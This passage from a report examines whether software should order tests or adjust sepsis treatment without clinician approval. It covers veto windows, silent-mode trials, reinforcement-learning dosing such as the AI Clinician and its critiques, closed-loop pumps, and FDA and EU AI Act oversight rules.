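Before a committee approves a written rule, its members can read it, object to part of it and work out which patients it will affect. With a model that has learned from thousands of records, they can only look at how it performed on past patients and decide whether that is good enough.

Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care*, developed models of this kind at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The models would order six common tests, such as urine tests and forearm X-rays, right after a child's triage, without a clinician's approval. They use 6,513 inputs, many of them medical terms from the triage nurse's notes.

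To avoid needless tests, the researchers set high thresholds and accepted that the models would miss many children, who would wait for a doctor as usual. On records held back for evaluation, the best models were right in 77% to 94% of the cases they selected, depending on the test. A case counted as right if a doctor had ordered the test or the child had a relevant diagnosis. These rates are far higher than the positive predictive values of sepsis software, partly because many of these tests are common and doctors' own orders count as correct answers.

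Ordering at triage would have placed the orders an average of 165 minutes sooner. At the chosen thresholds, the models would have correctly ordered about 5,900 tests over the year, in at most 7.6% of visits. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models could speed up care for 22.3% of visits, but that figure is the share of all visits in which a child had any of the six tests.

The urine model also produced more false positives for girls aged two to ten than for boys the same age. A committee could not have seen this by inspecting the model, and the researchers found it only because they compared results by sex. They could not compare results by race because the hospital did not record it at the time.

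A written rule isn't necessarily more accurate than a learned model, as the thousands of normal lactate results in Minnesota show. But staff there could see that surgery was triggering the alert, and they raised the threshold for a longer period after some operations. Correcting a learned model usually means retraining it and measuring its performance again. A committee that puts a risk score in a standing order should therefore approve a particular version and threshold for its own hospital, and review that approval when either changes.

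### What a veto window protects

An order with a veto window takes effect unless someone objects in time. The best evidence on such defaults comes from palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at 15 clinics in Tennessee, reported in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*. At seven of the clinics, a program used guideline criteria to select patients with advanced cancer, and the clinician received a message about each one. If the clinician did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a palliative care visit.

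Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients. Within 12 weeks, 44% of patients at these clinics had a visit, compared with 8% at the others. Fewer of the patients who died at these clinics had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, but survival and reported quality of life were no better.

Hospitals saw a similar effect when they ordered a palliative care consultation for seriously ill patients unless the doctor cancelled it. Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care* reports that the share of patients who had one rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, and consultations came 1.2 days sooner.

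Defaults clearly change what happens to patients, but a lack of objections doesn't show that doctors agreed, because some of the clinicians in Tennessee may never have read the message. Research staff also protected patients by checking each chart before the message went out, and patients could protect themselves by refusing a visit. More than a third of those the nurse was due to phone did not agree to one. But a patient who is confused at 3 a.m. may be unable to refuse an antibiotic.

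In sepsis the veto window would have to be minutes long. If F(w) is the chance that a clinician looks at the order within w minutes, and s is the chance that a clinician who looks stops a needless one, then the window prevents a share F(w) × s of needless orders. With a window of zero, the software acts at once and any review comes later, while a window with no time limit amounts to requiring approval, because the order never goes ahead without a clinician.

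Suppose software orders antibiotics for 100 patients over a series of night shifts, 15 of whom have sepsis, about the same share as at Tufts. A doctor who reviews the orders stops 75% of the needless ones and 29% of the needed ones, as clinicians did when they judged TREWS alerts. The chances that she reviews an order in time are invented.

| Window | Assumed chance that she looks in time | Needless orders stopped, of 85 | Needless orders that go ahead | Right orders wrongly stopped, of 15 |
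|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10% | 6 | 79 | Fewer than 1 |
| 15 minutes | 30% | 19 | 66 | 1 |
| 60 minutes | 75% | 48 | 37 | 3 |
| No limit (approval required) | 100%, eventually | 64 | 21 | 4 |

With a 15-minute window, more than three quarters of the needless orders go ahead, even though the doctor is fairly good at recognising them. Improving her judgement would not help much, because 70% would still go ahead even if she stopped every needless order she saw.

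The average response rate may also overstate the protection. Suppose she looks at half of the orders within 15 minutes on quiet nights and a tenth on busy ones. Her average across nights is 30% if the two kinds are equally common. But busy nights probably bring more sick patients and therefore more orders. If three quarters of the orders come on busy nights, she looks at only 20% of all orders in time, and the window stops 13 needless orders instead of 19.

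A hospital can improve on this without making patients wait longer. A 15-minute window could run during the half-hour or so that staff typically take to start an antibiotic after the order. If the doctor hasn't opened the message when the window closes, the software could pass the order to a second clinician, much as Henry Ford's alert moves to a second nurse. The software could also cancel unread orders for risky treatments, such as two litres of fluid, and let unread orders for a lactate test go ahead.

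A hospital should measure F(w) before relying on it. The record system can log when clinicians open messages about tests they can safely ignore, which gives the response rate for each ward and shift.

### Testing in silent mode

Before software acts, a hospital can test it silently on live patients, as Mass General Brigham did with the Epic model. *STEP* (2026), which describes a system for running such trials in pathology, explains that the trials test whether the data arrive on time and whether predictions are accurate and come early enough to use. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

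Silent testing is now a common stage of development. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) used language models to classify 8,532 registered trials of medical AI and put 21% of them at this stage. Only 184 trials, or about 2%, involved software that can change treatment without a person reviewing each decision, and about two thirds of those concerned blood sugar.

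Researchers could test automatic orders by having the software record each order it would have placed, and when. They could then count the extra tests per day, see how often a doctor later ordered the same test, and measure the time saved. SickKids has taken this approach with its models. *Artificial intelligence* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, March 2025) reported that most of the hospital's emergency department models were in a silent trial and awaiting final approval, with clinical use expected by early 2026.

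A less strict version shows staff the output only after they have decided. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital answered each question about preparing a patient for surgery themselves before asking a chatbot, then recorded whether its answer matched theirs. This protects the current patient, but the chatbot's answers may influence how staff treat the next one.

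A hospital has to let the software act to find out how clinicians will respond to an order that has already taken effect, whether they will stop checking for sepsis themselves, and whether earlier tests help patients, because silent mode can't show any of these.

### Widening authority in stages

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that medical software should be allowed to act only after it has proved trustworthy. In their scheme, a system first monitors and raises alerts, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes limited action under supervision. They report no data on patient outcomes. The table applies the same idea to sepsis, and its conditions are suggestions.

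| Stage | Condition for starting | Reason to step back | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | The model works on the hospital's past records | Missing or late data | Widely used, and measures accuracy and expected workload |
| Alerts | Staff can handle the volume that silent mode predicts | Fewer appropriate responses than at the start | Trials and observational studies suggest a modest benefit |
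| Prepared orders | Chart reviews show that staff handle most alerts correctly | Doctors sign too quickly to have read the order | Small studies that changed several things at once |
| Automatic lactate tests | The orders recorded in silent mode are mostly useful | Many more tests without earlier treatment | In use under fixed rules, with no trial of outcomes. Learned models remain a proposal in sepsis |
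| Automatic antibiotics or fluids | A randomised trial against prompt review by a clinician | Any serious harm from a needless treatment | None in sepsis |

A short run without accidents is not enough to justify moving up a stage. If reviewers check n orders and find no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful orders could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one order in 1,000 does harm, a hospital would need to check about 3,000 orders and find no harmful ones. At six automatic orders a day, that would take more than 16 months. Hospitals that use the same version of the system could pool their results, although its performance may differ between them.

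Each stage also needs an off switch that someone on duty can use. A charge nurse who sees the software order the same test repeatedly at 3 a.m. should be able to turn it off without waiting for a committee. Staff have to know at once when the software is turned off, because they may have stopped ordering the test themselves. The software should also return to silent mode after a major update, since the new version may need a different threshold.

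A model's performance can drift as patients, staff habits and record-keeping change. Singh and colleagues had only one year of data, so they could not tell how often their models would need retraining. A hospital could recalculate the share of useful orders for every ward each month, but automatic orders make usefulness harder to judge because nobody can see what the doctor would have done without them. One solution is to turn off the automatic lactate order for a small random share of patients and let staff decide whether to test them, as they do now. Comparing the two groups would show whether the software still finds patients whom staff would miss, and whether those patients get treated sooner.

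## Software that chooses or adjusts treatment

Ordering a lactate test automatically takes a single decision, but treating septic shock requires someone to revise doses of fluid and vasopressor for days. Researchers have tried to automate these repeated decisions with reinforcement learning, which searches past records for the doses most likely to lead to survival. Closed-loop control aims only to hold one measured quantity, such as blood sugar, near a target that a person has set. Closed-loop devices already treat people without anyone approving each dose, while reinforcement learning for sepsis has mostly been tested on old records and in simulations.

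### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). They built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. It could learn only from what doctors had already done, unlike a chess program, which can learn by playing millions of games against itself.

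The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks, each described by 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program then sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar blocks, called states. Patients move from one state to another as they get better or worse.

In each state the software can choose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 combinations.

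| Level | Fluid over four hours | Vasopressor, as norepinephrine (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 1–50 mL | Up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 mL | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 mL | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | More than 530 mL | More than 0.45 |

The team counted how often each combination took patients from one state to another, and ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times. A patient who survived earned the software 100 points and a patient who died cost it 100, with nothing in between. The value Q of giving treatment a in state s is then:

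Q(s, a) = the sum, over every possible next state s′, of T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × the value of the best treatment in s′]

T is the probability of moving to s′, and R is the reward on arrival, which is zero unless the patient has died or gone home. The factor of 0.99 makes a later reward count slightly less than an earlier one. If one dose led straight to survival for 70% of patients and death for 30%, its value would be 40. A dose with an 80% survival rate would have a value of 60, so the software would choose it.

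Komorowski and colleagues then applied the finished policy to 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. The doctors gave a vasopressor 17% of the time, while the policy recommended one 30% of the time.

### Valuing a policy that nobody has tried

Treating patients with an untested policy could kill them, so the team had to estimate the policy's value from patients whom doctors had treated without it. The method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the software would have done. For each four-hour step, it takes the probability that the software would choose the treatment the patient received and divides it by the probability that a doctor would. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay.

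By this estimate, the AI Clinician's policy was worth 84.5 points and the doctors' 56.9. Ignoring the 0.99 factor, those values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Such a large fall in deaths should raise suspicion, since Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to find new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), whose co-authors include three of the AI Clinician's developers, explains how such estimates go wrong. The researchers trained a similar model on the same Boston database and found that, of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the advised treatment at every step. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks instead of 13. Matches become rarer as stays get longer because the treatment has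 to match the advice in every block. If doctors chose the advised combination half the time, only one patient in about 8,000 would match over 13 blocks.

The AI Clinician's developers reduced this problem by assuming that the software would follow its own advice 99% of the time and choose another treatment 1% of the time, so that no patient's weight fell to zero. This helps only a little, because if the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 combinations, a single disagreement still cuts a patient's weight about 2,400-fold compared with agreement on an equally common treatment.

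Hidden confounding is harder to fix. Suppose a doctor sees mottled skin that nobody records, raises the vasopressor, and the patient dies. In the data, a patient who looked no sicker than others got more of the drug and died, so the drug looks harmful. Gottesman and colleagues found that their models tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better, even though there was almost no data on it.

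The reward also comes too late to show which decision mattered. A stay can include 20 dosing decisions, followed by one outcome. Gottesman and colleagues contrast this with diabetes, where software can get feedback on blood sugar at every step.

Even the 750 states are less reliable than they seem. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

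Komorowski and colleagues also reported that patients whose doses were closest to the software's advice died least often. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the advice with random doses or with no treatment at all, so the result isn't independent support for the software. The pattern can arise just because sicker patients get larger doses and die more often.

### The developers' replies

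In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs often scored better than the doctors. The system's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2019) that the estimate for that policy counts only patients who received no drugs, and those patients are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician can't be benefiting from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors do.

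That answers the criticism that the software had simply learned to do nothing. It is also an admission that the scoring method can give a policy a higher score for selecting healthier patients, and a policy could select them in less obvious ways.

The developers also pointed out that the software chooses only among treatments that doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the advised treatment. But in the other 237, almost a third of the total, 5% or fewer had, so the advice there rests on rare decisions.

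The two sides are closer on the main point than the tone of their exchange suggests. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to dose patients directly and needed prospective testing. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulation that supports their caution. Oberst and Sontag used simulated sepsis patients so that they could compare a policy's estimated results with what happened to the patients. The standard methods rated a learned policy highly, but the simulated patients did badly on it.

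### Ruling out dangerous doses

Ruling out the worst doses might be enough for a hospital that doesn't know the best one. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked experts to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them in the Boston records.

| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Doctors made that decision |
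|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in three of the situations, and the difference in the third row could have been due to chance. The team then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. In total, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original software made 20,079, and the retrained version made 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors.

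Some of the doctors' apparent errors were probably deliberate. Festor and colleagues mention patients with bleeding around the brain, who may need unusually high blood pressure, and dying patients whose doctors left low blood pressure untreated. The study did not measure whether the hazardous decisions led to worse outcomes.

A 12% reduction would also be a weak safeguard for a system acting alone. A penalty makes the software less likely to choose a dangerous dose but doesn't forbid it, and the retrained version still chose one nearly 19,000 times. An autonomous pump would need a separate rule that blocks such doses. Even that rule would stop only the mistakes its designers anticipated. Festor and colleagues list giving fluid to patients with heart failure among the hazards a finished system would still have to address.

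### Running it beside real patients

In the 2018 IEEE Spectrum article *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*, the developers said the first hospital tests would hide the software's advice from the treating doctors. One developer, Aldo Faisal, also imagined the software controlling the pumps that deliver fluid and drugs, though the article adds that a human would oversee it.

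Progress since then has been slow. According to Imperial College London's trial registration, *AI Clinician XP2*, the first study, XP1, ran the software on batches of patient data and showed them to off-duty intensive care doctors. XP2 is meant to run the software in real time on bedside computers in four London intensive care units, with senior doctors evaluating it. The planned 64 participants include both patients and doctors. In February 2026, more than seven years after the original paper, the registry still listed XP2 as not yet enrolling. XP2 is a feasibility study to prepare for a randomised trial, so it could not show whether the software's advice saves lives.

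### Newer learning systems

Most recent work has improved the learning methods but relies on the same kind of evidence. The systems in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) and *medR* (2026) again choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor using intensive care records. The first paper states that testing on live patients was not an option.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to stay closer to what doctors do. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes several doses, and a separate program picks the one with the best estimated outcome. The records used to evaluate the software should therefore include more patients whose treatment resembles its advice. Its estimated value was higher than the doctors', but that estimate still comes from old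 records. A second language model writes the explanation after the dose is chosen, so a reviewer can use it to check the patient's data but can't learn from it why the program selected that dose.

Gaps in the records can also change the assessment of a treatment policy. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) re-examined sepsis patients from the Boston database with a method that allows for unrecorded treatments. The method favoured always giving intravenous fluid over never giving it, though neither is a sensible way to treat patients. The paper concludes that accounting for unrecorded treatments may change how a policy scores.

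Software that scores better than doctors on average may still do worse for some patients. The model that Sivaraman and colleagues used in their experiment with 228 physicians scored higher overall than doctors' recorded treatment. Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, however, the model scored 2.98 points lower, although the confidence interval included zero. It did about as well as usual in patients with high SOFA scores, so severity alone doesn't explain the drop. A hospital therefore couldn't make such a system safe just by leaving treatment of the sickest patients to doctors.

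The largest recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), examined only when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. It used data on 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. Jason Lesnick reports in a JournalFeed summary that, under the model, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who did, and it would have been started at a lower dose of norepinephrine. When treatment agreed with the model, the odds of death were 19% lower after adjustment.

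Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs are much less encouraging. *ABC'S of AI* cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04) and advises caution about the larger benefit. Better timing could explain some of the gap, since the trials did not test the model's rule, but so could hidden differences between patients. As the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

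### How a closed loop works

A closed-loop device takes a measurement, compares it with a target, adjusts the treatment and measures again, so it doesn't have to determine what makes patients survive.

A hypothetical pump gives norepinephrine to hold mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg. It checks the pressure every minute and changes the infusion rate by 0.002 µg/kg/min for each mm Hg of error. At a pressure of 58, it raises the rate by 0.014. A minute later the pressure is 61, so it adds another 0.008. If the pressure reaches 66, it lowers the rate by 0.002. The rule is crude and doesn't specify the right dose for this patient, but the pump corrects each mistake at the next reading.

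This works only if the effect shows up quickly. If the drug took ten minutes to act, the pressure would stay at 58 and the pump would raise the rate ten times, by 0.14 in total, before the first increase had any effect. The pressure would then overshoot the target. A designer can slow the pump down or have it predict the effect of doses already given, but both make the pump less able to correct an unexpected change in pressure.

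The AI Clinician makes one decision every four hours. The pump in the example would make 240 decisions in that time, and a reading after each one would show whether it helped.

### Insulin and blood pressure

Automated insulin delivery is the most familiar medical closed loop. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and have to replace it. A sensor under the skin estimates their blood sugar every few minutes, a program calculates the dose, and a wearable pump delivers it. The usual aim is to keep blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L) for as much of the day as possible and to minimize time below 70, because very low blood sugar can cause seizures and death.

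Insulin is difficult to control this way because an injected dose keeps working for hours and the pump can't remove it. The program therefore tracks insulin that is still active and cuts the dose when it predicts a low reading. Many systems also ask the wearer to enter meals, because sugar from food can arrive faster than the insulin can act on it. If the sensor fails, the pump can return to a preset background rate. The wearer can also eat something sugary and take over, so the person on the loop is often the wearer rather than a clinician.

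Blood pressure responds to vasopressors much faster than blood sugar does to insulin, which makes the pump in the example technically plausible. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues describe automatic control of blood pressure as an active area of research, with several teams offering solutions. They object that restoring the pressure is the part of the problem doctors already know how to approach. Automatic control doesn't determine which patients need a vasopressor, when to start it or how to balance it against fluid. Trials comparing blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in deaths, so a pump could hold its target perfectly without saving more lives than a nurse who adjusts the drug by hand.

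### When no clinician could arrive

An implanted defibrillator acts without waiting for a clinician. It monitors the heart's rhythm through a wire and gives an electric shock if it detects ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. It can't wait because the patient loses consciousness within seconds and usually dies within minutes without treatment.

Here, review would take longer than the patient can survive, so under the act-or-wait rule the benefit of acting at once is the whole benefit of treatment. Suppose a shock lowers the risk of death by 90 percentage points in a patient who needs it, and a needless shock does as much harm as raising that risk by one point. The device should then act whenever the chance of fibrillation is above about 1%. In practice, it can detect fibrillation with far more certainty than that, because it measures the heart's electrical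 signal directly.

Implantable defibrillators can give needless shocks, for example when the heart is beating fast for a harmless reason or a damaged wire produces false signals. These shocks are painful and frightening. Doctors can reduce them by programming the device to wait and see whether the abnormal rhythm persists, or in some cases to try painless pacing first. After a shock, the device checks the rhythm again before it gives another.

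### The same conditions in sepsis

These devices all measure what they control, continuously or nearly so, and detect the effect of each action soon enough to adjust the next. Their designers limit how much they can give, and when something fails, they have a fallback that is safer than continuing. Sepsis treatments vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Condition | Vasopressors | Fluids | Antibiotics |
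|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous measurement | Yes, with a pressure sensor in an artery | Only in part, since blood pressure doesn't show how much fluid the patient needs | No, cultures can take days and often find nothing |
| Fast visible effect | Minutes for blood pressure | Minutes for blood pressure, but hours or days for fluid overload | Often a day or more |
| Bounded dose | A maximum rate and a maximum change per step | A small maximum volume before someone reassesses | A standard dose, with little to adjust |
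| Safe fallback | Hold the last rate briefly and call a nurse | Stop the infusion, though the fluid already given remains | Cancel later doses, though the first remains |

Adjusting vasopressors comes closest to meeting all four, although starting them ranked last among the actions that software could take before a clinician agrees. Starting the drug requires knowing why blood pressure is low, while adjusting it mostly requires a reliable reading and a target. The fallback should also avoid stopping the drug suddenly, because that can make blood pressure collapse.

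Fluids are less suited to closed-loop control. Festor and colleagues call the patient's fluid status "very difficult" to measure, and describe central venous pressure, which they used in its place, as a poor substitute. A loop that gave fluid whenever blood pressure fell could keep meeting its blood pressure target for hours while fluid collected in the lungs.

Software has almost nothing to control in antibiotic treatment. The difficult decisions are whether to give an antibiotic and which one to choose, and no measurement taken ten minutes later can show whether those decisions were right. Software that started antibiotics automatically would act on a single prediction, with no feedback to correct it.

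### Why the diagnosis comes first

A doctor makes the difficult judgement before an insulin pump or defibrillator is switched on. The doctor has already diagnosed diabetes, or decided that the patient's heart is likely to develop a dangerous rhythm, and has chosen the settings. The device then treats only that problem in that patient.

In sepsis the diagnosis is the uncertain part, and a closed-loop pump can hide a wrong one. Suppose the woman on the surgical ward has low blood pressure at 3 a.m. because she is bleeding inside her abdomen. A pump working as designed can raise her norepinephrine and bring the pressure back to 65 for a while. The monitor then looks normal, and no alarm brings a doctor to her bed while she continues to bleed.

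When software adjusts a vasopressor, the order of steps matters more than the quality of the controller. A clinician could first examine the patient, rule out bleeding and heart failure, diagnose septic shock and start the drug. Software could then adjust the dose within limits the clinician has set, and a nurse could stop it. The software should also call the clinician if the dose keeps rising, even when blood pressure is on target, because a patient who needs more and more of the drug to maintain a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg is getting worse or has another problem.

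## Regulation, licensing and liability

Neither American device law nor the European Union's AI Act bans medical software that acts without a clinician. Regulators have licensed a program that diagnoses an eye disease with no doctor involved, and Utah is testing one meant to renew prescriptions by itself. Regulators have been more cautious about sepsis, where the monitor cleared in the US in 2026 may only display a warning.

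### When decision support becomes a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the law counts some software as a device. Since 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions has escaped regulation if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from a monitor or laboratory instrument.
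2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations but does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her check the basis of a recommendation herself, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. For example, the FDA doesn't regulate a program that estimates a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is also a device, even if it uses only ordinary data from the patient's record.

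It used to be unclear whether the FDA's device rules covered sepsis alarms. The agency brought them under those rules in its 2022 guidance, according to an article posted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It revised that guidance in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA did not seek public comment on the revision and that its stated aim was to cut unnecessary regulation. The FDA now tolerates some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The software must still meet the other conditions, so sepsis alarms do not benefit from the change.

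Urgency is the best argument for letting software act without waiting for a clinician, and it is also the FDA's reason for regulating the software. These positions are compatible because the patient depends on the software being right when a clinician has no time to catch a mistake. Someone should therefore test the software before a hospital uses it.

The same conditions apply to the designs that hospitals already use. A screen that lists guideline-based orders for a doctor to choose from is not a device. Software that read the chart and ordered an antibiotic by itself would replace the doctor's judgement, so it would almost certainly be a device. But the guidance isn't binding, and hospitals have used sepsis alarms for years without waiting for clearance. Bayesian Health (2026) says that continuous sepsis monitors have historically been outside FDA oversight, though the company sells a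 cleared product and so benefits from the comparison.

### The sepsis monitor cleared in 2026

Bayesian Health's product grew out of the TREWS research at Johns Hopkins. The FDA cleared it on 30 April 2026, and the company announced the decision on 12 May. According to the clearance record (FDA, 2026), the software makes a new prediction within an hour of new data arriving. It uses 115 items from the hospital record, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders.

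The device may display "Sepsis Risk High" in an adult patient's chart, with a summary of the factors that may have contributed. Clinicians have to consider the flag together with their own assessment and other laboratory data, and should not use it as the sole basis for deciding that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours.

Nothing in the record allows the device to order a test, start a drug or control a pump. The FDA also specifies that software of this type is not meant to monitor patients' response to sepsis treatment, which a closed loop would need as feedback.

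A hospital could still connect the flag to its own automatic order. An automatic order for antibiotics would in effect make the flag the sole basis for treatment, contrary to the device's stated use. An automatic lactate test would be easier to defend because it does not settle the diagnosis, but the clearance covers neither arrangement. Bayesian Health would probably need a new clearance to sell a version that placed orders, because the FDA did not authorise any plan for later changes.

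The company tested the device on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, 233 of which involved sepsis.

| Measure | Result (95% confidence interval) | Target for the lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis that it flagged | 79.4% (74.2–84.6) | Above 80%, missed |
| Encounters without sepsis that it did not flag | 89.5% (88.8–90.2) | Above 80%, met |
| Flags that were right | 11.7% (10.0–13.2) | None stated |

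The FDA cleared the device despite the missed target, citing its overall performance. The company used the 510(k) route, which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison device was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA (2024) had authorised two years earlier. ImmunoScore scores a patient once, after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. The new device has a harder task because it monitors all adult patients, only about 3% of whom had sepsis in the test.

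The patient had sepsis in roughly 19% of flagged encounters, similar to the results for version 2 of Epic's model. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so these figures don't show how much warning the device gives.

In its announcement, Bayesian Health said that patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time. That figure comes from the TREWS study, which had no group of patients without the software. The FDA's summary contains no claim about deaths.

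On 2 September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the public insurer that mainly covers older Americans, had approved a New Technology Add-on Payment for the device. These payments give hospitals extra money for cases in which they use a new product. This gives hospitals a financial reason to choose cleared over uncleared software. The payment is not evidence that the device saves lives, because products with the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which this one had, can qualify without showing that they improve on existing care.

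### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and it lists what the person supervising a system must be able to do. The right-hand column applies that list to a hypothetical system that orders sepsis treatment.

| The overseer must be able to | On a hospital ward |
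|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it misses some cases, and notice that laboratory results have stopped arriving |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Avoid treating the lack of an alert as proof that a patient is well |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Cancel an antibiotic order |
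| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Turn off automatic dosing without suddenly cutting off a vasopressor |

Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It does not require a clinician to approve each action, so a system with a human on the loop could comply. Full autonomy in sepsis care would be harder to justify, because nobody would be able to override an order for an individual patient. Hospitals have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

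The law can't make every action reversible, and it doesn't limit how many patients or orders one person can oversee. A doctor overseeing 40 patients may have a working stop button but still notice a problem too late for it to help.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law. These include most medical devices that use AI, so this date should apply to most sepsis software. The date is 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triaging emergency patients. A company whose sepsis software also sorts patients on arrival may therefore have to meet the earlier deadline.

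### An eye test with no doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, but early treatment usually prevents this. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for the damage without a doctor. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The program then either reports more than mild disease and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis.

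Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company behind the program, and his colleagues published the main trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites and compared the program's results with those of a specialist reading centre. Among the 819 people they could analyse, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. About a quarter of these people had more than mild disease, so roughly three in four positive results were correct.

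The trial tested whether the program gave the right diagnosis and did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight. But a false positive leads only to an eye examination, and a patient the program misses should have another test within a year.

The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the program's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. This is reasonable because the clinic's doctor does not interpret the photographs and may not be trained to. The clinic remains responsible for its own mistakes, such as failing to pass on a referral.

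### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot, announced on 6 January in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), goes further because the software authorises a drug. Doctronic's software can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits each renewal to 30, 60 or 90 days and excludes new prescriptions, addictive drugs and changes to treatment. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to these terms.

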